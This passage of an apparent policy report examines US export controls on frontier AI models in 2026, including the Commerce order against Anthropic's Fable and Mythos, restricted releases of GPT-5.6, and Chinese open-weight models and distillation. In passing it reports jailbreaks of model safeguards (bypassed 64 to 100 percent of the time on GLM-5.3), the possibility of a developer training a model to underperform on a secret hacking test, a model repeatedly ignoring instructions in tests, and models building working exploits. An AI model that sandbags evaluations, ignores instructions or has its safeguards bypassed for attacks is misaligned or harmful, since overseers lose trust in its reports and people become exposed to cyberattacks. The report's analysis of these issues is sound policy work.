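For ordinary users, the government's best argument is that the model's answers can themselves contain controlled technology. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattack. If Fable writes a working exploit for a customer abroad, the customer receives that information directly, even without access to the weights. Most answers are harmless, so to justify cutting off all foreign use Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous ones, which made the dispute over the jailbreak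 legally important.

But the letter did not rely on that theory. It named the two models, not any category of answers, and Mayer Brown notes that it identified no controlled item for which the models were necessary. The military-intelligence ground has a similar problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used a provision about listed countries to require licences for all foreign persons worldwide. Commerce could answer that an intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, which is a good practical argument but does little to justify reading the regulation so broadly.

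The critics had the stronger argument about ordinary hosted use under the regulations then in force. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. No court ruled on the question, so the government could use the same legal theory in another letter.

Commerce had other tools, each with drawbacks. It could have temporarily classified models like these under 0Y521, a category BIS keeps for items it has not yet listed. Mayer Brown favours this because other developers would then know which technical features concern the government. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but the statute behind it forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

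### Questions about procedure

Commerce had already used is-informed letters fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and it had often followed them with a public rule. This letter covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it, whereas the earlier ones applied to a few named counterparties.

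Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would lead the department to lift the restriction. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had applied the same standard to all of them.

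Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This does not address the members' point that Lutnick had also invoked a statute with its own procedure. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the government had made its own assessment, which was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

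Criticism at the hearing came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to governing by private letter, and the Republican Keith Self questioned whether Congress should pay for more enforcement before examining the policy. Anthropic took a similar position. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) makes the related complaint that the government had no standard way to assess a security problem in a model and no remedy milder than emergency controls or private pressure.

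### Access by organisation

While Mythos 5 was offline, OpenAI updated a similar product, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without facing similar restrictions. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) compared the two on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent and Mythos 5 83.8 percent. One benchmark cannot show that the two were equally dangerous, but the scores were close enough that the difference in treatment needed an explanation, and neither OpenAI nor the White House gave one. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected a grudge against the company.

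Within days, the government took a milder step to restrict OpenAI as well. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials did not impose a licence requirement, so the legal question about hosted access did not arise.

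OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 partners on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). The limit applied to all three versions of the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle version, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, so restricting Terra denied customers a lower price more than a new general capability. The company also wrote that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

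CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to the phrase and said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary system of early government access to new models and barred mandatory licensing.

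| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 named US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Public, worldwide | Named US organisations, with talks about others | About 20 approved partners |
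| From 9 July | Public, worldwide | Approved partners | Public |

The official was right about the law, but in practice a company deciding whether to cooperate had to consider the June letter. Kessler made this connection when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A few days after the first letter, Kahn (2026) had argued in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it. The treatment of GPT-5.6 supports Kahn's argument better than the Anthropic case does, because officials got much the same result without using any legal power.

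In mid-July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the White House had taken over the choice of early recipients more generally (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme called Daybreak. According to Quartz (2026), a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, would have authority to decide which partners got new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) records that the White House again called participation voluntary. The annex to Lutnick's second letter and Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 preview show that officials approved individual recipients in June, but it is much less certain whether Gold Eagle has made this routine.

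How an organisation gets approved is not public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a place on the list as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic's description of the first recipients of Mythos 5 as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". This suggests one criterion, but a company outside that group had no published standard to meet and no obvious place to apply.

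The 2025 Diffusion Rule also distinguished between companies, but mainly by country. A manufacturer headquartered in Germany was in Tier 1 and could use any hosted American model. In late June 2026 the same manufacturer could not use Mythos 5, and neither could most American companies. A Chinese citizen employed by an organisation on the list could use it, because Lutnick's exemption for foreign employees covered all nationalities. Country still mattered, however, because every organisation on that first list was American.

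### What allied governments got

This arrangement did not guarantee access for US allies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported at the start of July that Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. OpenAI also had partners for its cyber work in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Allied governments therefore had access to a strong American model for cyber defence throughout the dispute, but not to Mythos, which many of them wanted.

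Several governments complained as much about the uncertainty as about being refused access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help design such controls instead of having them imposed. The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in late June, but this did not give them access to the models. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes European NATO members demanding access in July while building their own military AI.

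The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, and gave no public reason. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model and that comparable American bodies had received Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the older Mythos 5.

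Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that the White House wanted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic to go through American review before the British institute tested them. The reason given was that the companies are American. The institute could still test the models after that review, but testing before release is only useful if there is time to act on the results, and a late start could leave the institute with very little.

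Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the June order as a "kill switch" aimed at them. That seems right about June, since the letter applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian ministry, and the shutdown also affected American customers. The September decisions are harder to explain as side effects, because the American and British testers had asked for the same thing and the US government put the American testers first.

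### The voluntary review and its gap

The executive order of 2 June gave officials about two months to design a system for early government access. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), participating developers let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release. Officials went through the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

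The known details come from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026, a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which of its employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

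The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the meetings included staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models.

The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: reviewing safeguards achieves little if anyone who downloads the model can remove them, and the administration wanted American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had said he was looking for ways to make American open source the world's preferred choice.

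The second reason is a coherent industrial policy, but the first is a weaker justification for the exclusion than it seems. Testing an open model's refusals is mostly wasted effort, but the government also wanted to know what models can do, and for that purpose early access is more useful for an open model than a closed one. If officials find a problem in a hosted model after release, the developer can add a classifier or switch the model off, as Anthropic did. Developers can't do this with published weights. The exclusion therefore leaves out the releases for which the days before publication matter most. In August this probably made little difference, since the most capable American models were closed and a foreign laboratory was unlikely to volunteer anyway. It would matter more if Cairncross got the open American models he hoped for.

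Most of the public criticism was about secrecy. Forlini (2026) reported one such reaction in the headline of *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes companies that were not invited. These companies did not know the thresholds or who the partners were. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the benchmarks behind the decision may be classified. There is a decent reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on it. That reason does not apply to the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, or to whether a foreign government can be one, which Axios could not establish.

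By early December 2026, the United States had not replaced these arrangements with a public rule, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would make review mandatory.

### If the weights had already been public

If Anthropic had published the weights of the model behind Fable and Mythos for download on 9 June, and Lutnick had sent the same letter three days later, the licence requirement would have had no legal effect on those weights. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. Lutnick also addressed the letter to only one company, so a cloud provider in Singapore or a university in Ohio with its own copy would have received no instruction.

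Whether Commerce could have restricted Anthropic's own hosted service is less clear. It could no longer have argued that a foreign customer's use of the model released controlled technology, since the customer was free to download the model. But it might still have argued that individual replies did. A reply is not published merely because the model that produced it is, and a reply containing a working exploit could still be "technology" under the regulations. If a court had accepted this argument, Commerce might have made Anthropic stop serving foreign customers, though they could have moved to another host the same day.

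The EAR would still have covered Anthropic's unpublished training methods and any later version it kept closed, and the separate limits on Americans helping foreign military-intelligence services would still have applied to its staff. Commerce could also have tried to rewrite the exclusion for published material, but that would have required more than a letter and come too late for the copies already downloaded.

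The settlement of 30 June would also have been impossible with open weights, because it depended on a new classifier running on Anthropic's servers, and a downloaded copy has no such classifier unless its user installs one. A list of trusted partners for Mythos would have had little point, since the public would have had the model that Mythos and Fable share, and users could have trained away any built-in refusals. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) distinguishes access to a capability from possession of the technology. The June letter worked so quickly because Anthropic's customers had access to the models but did not possess them.

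Commerce faced a similar problem in June with a foreign model, Kimi K2.7. The model could find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report, and a letter to Anthropic could not restrict it. It was far weaker than Mythos 5 at its best, so the order still kept some capabilities from foreign users. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, nevertheless judged that the shutdown had helped Chinese competitors gain ground.

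## Chinese open-weight models as substitutes for restricted ones

In the months after the June shutdown, Chinese developers published models much stronger than Kimi K2.7, and countries in low access tiers could download any of them. By November, some came close to the American frontier on some tests but were still clearly behind on others.

### The strongest open-weight models of late 2026

The largest Chinese open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, the main public download site for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source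 ecosystem* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily Online, calls it the largest open-source model in the world.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by extensively training Kimi K3, which it had published in July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Users have broad but not unlimited rights to both models. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro, and it allowed developers anywhere to download, run and adapt K3 for internal research or products, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

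GLM-5.3, developed by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), is the strongest open model at finding and exploiting software flaws on most outside tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought the model capable enough to hold back its weights for two weeks in August while strengthening the safeguards. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that this version carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including resale.

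Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish models of similar rank. *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, an October round-up of open models (Brand and Lambert, 2026), puts DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash first. Alibaba announced in July that it would publish Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

These models nearly match American ones on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an AI agent completes programming tasks on a computer, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro would have been a good replacement for a customer who had lost access to an American coding model. But open developers have concentrated most on coding, so the result doesn't show that their models are as close in other abilities.

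### Measuring the capability lag

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a detailed estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For each open model it tested, the institute found an older closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two release dates.

The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, at levels from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

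UK AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight, partly because it had few such networks to test on. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long plan, which is weak evidence about its hacking skill. In similar internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. American officials allege that Chinese developers narrowed it partly by distillation.

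American testers at CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. They judged its overall ability to be level with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index and has a separate version for cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates for other abilities, including visual reasoning.

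| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, models of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, whole networks | About 7 for the best open model |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

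These estimates give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. A government planning a restriction needs to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched, and the two numbers are the same only if progress is steady. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute said its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Six months later, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

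The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag between closed and open models at each level of ability. It divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and calculates the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. This method leaves out the levels that open models have not yet reached, which may have the longest lags, so it too can understate the lag.

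### How long a restriction withholds an ability

A restriction withholds an ability from a customer until somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent or the customer gets access some other way, whichever comes first. If R is the day the restriction starts, O the day an open equivalent appears and A the day the customer gets access, the ability is withheld for

min(O, A) − R.

A restriction withholds nothing if an open equivalent already exists on the day it takes effect. Whether one exists can depend on the customer and on which of the model's abilities they need. Anthropic argued in June that there was already an open equivalent for the narrow technique in the Amazon report. It may have been right, but there was not yet an open equivalent for everything else Fable could do.

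Foreign customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for 13 days. Both restrictions ended long before any open model caught up. Downloadable models hardly mattered as substitutes in those weeks. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the Fable shutdown, but CAISI found it less capable at hacking than models already on public sale, such as Claude Opus 4.8. A foreign customer who only wanted the best available replacement for Fable would have chosen another American hosted model.

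Mythos Preview is the only case in 2026 where an open model arguably ended the restriction. Anthropic limited it to chosen partners in April because it could build complete exploits without human help. In September, the company's own paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, which would mean the ability stayed restricted for about five months. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since GLM-5.3 is a competitor and a five-month head start makes the limited release look wise. Epoch's index suggests the restriction lasted longer, because GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up by October.

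Other tests place GLM-5.3 somewhere between these views. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an open model, but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who needs only this capability can already use an open model instead of a restricted one.

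BIS designed the 2025 Diffusion Rule to impose a longer delay, about twelve months, on the clusters of approved Tier 2 operators. The lag of four to seven months looks roughly half as long, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. BIS chose its figure in advance and for hardware, whereas testers measured the lag between finished models, whose quality also depends on data and training methods. The lag also describes the best open developer anywhere in the world, while the cap applied to each Tier 2 company separately.

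By these two figures, a Tier 2 company that obeyed the rule could have been about a year behind in the cluster it could train on and about half a year behind in the models it could run. The rule would still have made it hard for that company to become a frontier developer, since downloading a model doesn't supply the means to train the next one. But the rule would have done much less to stop the company, or its government, from using a model near the frontier.

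A constant six-month lag can also matter more in years when closed models improve quickly, as they did in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 157 on Epoch's cyber index in March, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171.

### Hardware for running a downloaded model

A weight stored at 4 bits takes up half a byte, so a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A standard server has eight chips like the H100, each with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of 640 gigabytes. One server can hold the whole model, with 140 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Storing the weights at 4 bits means rounding them, which slightly reduces accuracy.

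Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits in three such servers. At 8 bits, the precision Hugging Face lists for the release, it takes 2,800 gigabytes and needs five. GLM-5.3 Flash takes 160 gigabytes at 4 bits, so half a server is enough. A university or a mid-sized ministry can afford any of these. Under the 2025 rule, the smallest allowance, 1,700 H100s a year, would have been enough to hold about 70 copies of K3.1 Pro, each on three servers.

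Individuals can also run open models, though not the largest. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Serving a whole population requires speed as well as memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. All the weights have to be in memory, but the model does much less arithmetic than its size suggests. If such a model uses 50 billion weights per token, at two operations per weight, it performs 10^11 operations per token. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but may achieve only a tenth of that when generating text, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Each chip would then produce about 1,000 tokens a second.

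If five million people each received 5,000 tokens a day, or a little under 4,000 words, the total would be 25 billion tokens a day, an average of 290,000 a second. Most people work at the same hours, so the operator might plan for three times the average, which would take about 870 chips. If the same people used AI agents that wrote 100,000 tokens a day for each of them, the operator would need about 17,000 chips. The real number could be a few times higher or lower, and processing long documents would add to it.

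The 870 chips are within the smallest yearly allowance in the 2025 rule. The 17,000 chips equal ten years of that allowance, or a third of a Tier 2 country's ordinary allowance. A chip restriction therefore does little to stop a country from providing a capable model to its officials and researchers, but much more to stop it from using AI agents across its economy. As agents take over more of the work, limiting their use becomes more valuable to whoever controls the chips than limiting access to a capable model.

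Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 in July because it had run out of computing power, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights later that month, which let other companies serve the model on their own machines.

Several of those hosts are large. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). A customer abroad can rent a Chinese model from such a host without owning any chips, but it then depends again on a provider that can refuse service and, in Fireworks' case, is subject to American law.

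### What a download does not replace

As substitutes, Chinese open-weight models fall short most clearly in the newest abilities. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5.

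These results were soon out of date. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of tasks, while K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent three months later. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

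Moonshot's decision affects the measure above because the date an open equivalent appears depends on what developers choose to publish as well as what they can build. In this case the cut made only a modest difference, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. A larger cut by all the leading developers, or a decision in Beijing to stop publication, would make everyone outside China wait longer for an open equivalent.

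A downloaded model may also be less dependable than its benchmark scores suggest. Researchers at Epoch gave six leading models eleven tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and building interactive data tools. No model met their standards reliably, but the closed ones did best on well-defined work like coding and data analysis. The open ones struggled even with that work, Mantell and Stewart report. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised K3's scores but also noticed some brittleness. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Closed models misbehave too, but the provider of a hosted model can correct it for every customer at once.

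Whoever runs a downloaded model needs engineers to keep the servers running, install new versions and find out why an answer was wrong, or has to pay someone else to do this. Hosting companies sell this service for open models, which helps countries that can still buy from them.

A downloaded open-weight model has two advantages over the restricted model it replaces. UK AISI points out that users can keep all their data on their own machines, and that nobody else can change or retire their copy of the model. A foreign hospital that had built a system on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight on 12 June, which could not have happened with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

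The other advantage is that the user decides which safeguards to keep. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They rightly present this as a danger, but accept that the model's abilities can also help defenders. A bank's security team in a country without access to Mythos could use GLM-5.3 to attack its own systems to find weak points, which Fable would often have refused to do.

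### Adoption abroad

Chinese open-weight models were popular well before the June shutdown. According to Hugging Face figures reported by Xinhua, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country. By March, users had made more modified versions of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Xinhua also cites a People's Daily figure of more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models.

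These outlets are Chinese state media with an obvious interest in the story, although the first two figures come from an American company's data. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once may serve a million people with it. The totals are worldwide and not broken down by country, so they cannot confirm Xinhua's claim that Southeast Asia has taken up Chinese models.

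Cloutier and colleagues, who analyse the AI industry, offer better evidence that people use the models for real work. They wrote in August that the previous two months had been a breakout period for open models. They thought almost nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

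The breakout period began soon after the June shutdown. The shutdown probably helped Chinese competitors, as CEPA thought, but other causes seem larger. Most of the year covered by the Hugging Face figures came before the shutdown. The demand that overwhelmed Moonshot came in mid-July, when Fable 5 was back on sale, and followed the launch of a much better Chinese model.

Price is another reason to switch. Moonshot charged a third of Fable 5's price for K3. UK AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. It estimated a cost per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 in one pair, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in another. At those prices, many customers would have moved some of their work to a Chinese model even without US restrictions. Isolating the effect of the shutdown would require comparing use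 in the same countries before and after 12 June, and separating customers who had relied on Fable from those who had not.

### Chinese suppliers and the value of a few months

Reinsch warned that refused buyers would go elsewhere, and open-weight models make this unusually easy. A company can try a Chinese model in an afternoon while keeping its American subscription. After a sudden shutdown, it has a reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve even if the American one is better. Once it has trained staff to use the reserve model and adapted its software to it, moving the rest of its work there becomes easier.

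The resulting dependence on China is weaker than it would be with telephone networks or a hosted Chinese service. Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of K3.1 Pro in Jakarta, and it receives no data from that copy unless the user sends it. The user still depends on China for the next version.

Defenders of the restrictions reply that even a lead of a few months can be valuable. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, before attackers had a comparable model. Much of that software is used worldwide, so a fix also protects people in countries that never had access to the model, provided they install it promptly. Delay is risky because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as Epoch's experiment with Firefox shows.

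That reply holds mainly for dangerous abilities that defenders can prepare for. When an insurer in São Paulo has to wait weeks to use the newest model to write its software, nobody uses the delay to strengthen defences. The insurer works a little more slowly, the American provider loses some revenue, and an open model of similar quality will probably arrive within the year anyway. The argument about Chinese suppliers therefore seems stronger for general-purpose use.

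The case for delaying wider access to hacking ability is good, but it depends on who can use the head start. A foreign electric utility without access to Mythos or OpenAI's cyber model could benefit from fixes to widely used software, but it could not search its own systems for vulnerabilities with a model of that class. It could do so only after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which became available to potential attackers at the same time.

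## Distillation and the proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

US officials and developers allege that Chinese laboratories trained their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other hosted systems, often against the providers' terms. If they are right, some of an American model's abilities can end up in weights that anyone can download, even when the model's own weights are kept secret. A foreign utility that downloads GLM-5.3, for example, may be using abilities that came partly from American models. In the second half of 2026, the Trump administration considered responding with sanctions, export restrictions and liability for American hosts, but it had adopted none of these by December.

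### How abilities pass from one model to another

In distillation, a developer chooses questions or tasks for a strong "teacher" model, discards its bad answers, and fine-tunes a "student" model on the rest so that it produces similar output. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. By April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers were working more systematically. They used two OpenAI models to generate material in languages other than Chinese,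 then refined and scored the results and trained smaller Qwen models on them.

Distillation appeals to developers mainly because it lowers costs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can pay for an expensive query once, keep the answer and train on it repeatedly. But a student model does not acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and the developer needs a capable student to begin with. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

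The 2025 Diffusion Rule's provision on distillation applied only to student models whose weights were not published. Anyone a model provider accepted as a customer could still collect the model's answers, train another model on them and publish its weights.

When Anthropic gave Mythos only to chosen partners, it also kept the model's outputs from laboratories that might have used them for distillation. A limited release can therefore delay an open-weight equivalent. This is an argument for tiering access by organisation, though its strength depends on how much Chinese developers' progress has relied on training on American models' outputs.

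### The allegations and the Chinese reply

By July 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites these figures while arguing against export controls on open models. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). In October Anthropic reported further large-scale distillation attempts and added safeguards. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

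The government had been making similar accusations since April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios said the government had information that the company had built the model by distilling Claude Fable 5. He also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disputed the White House account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

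In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data.

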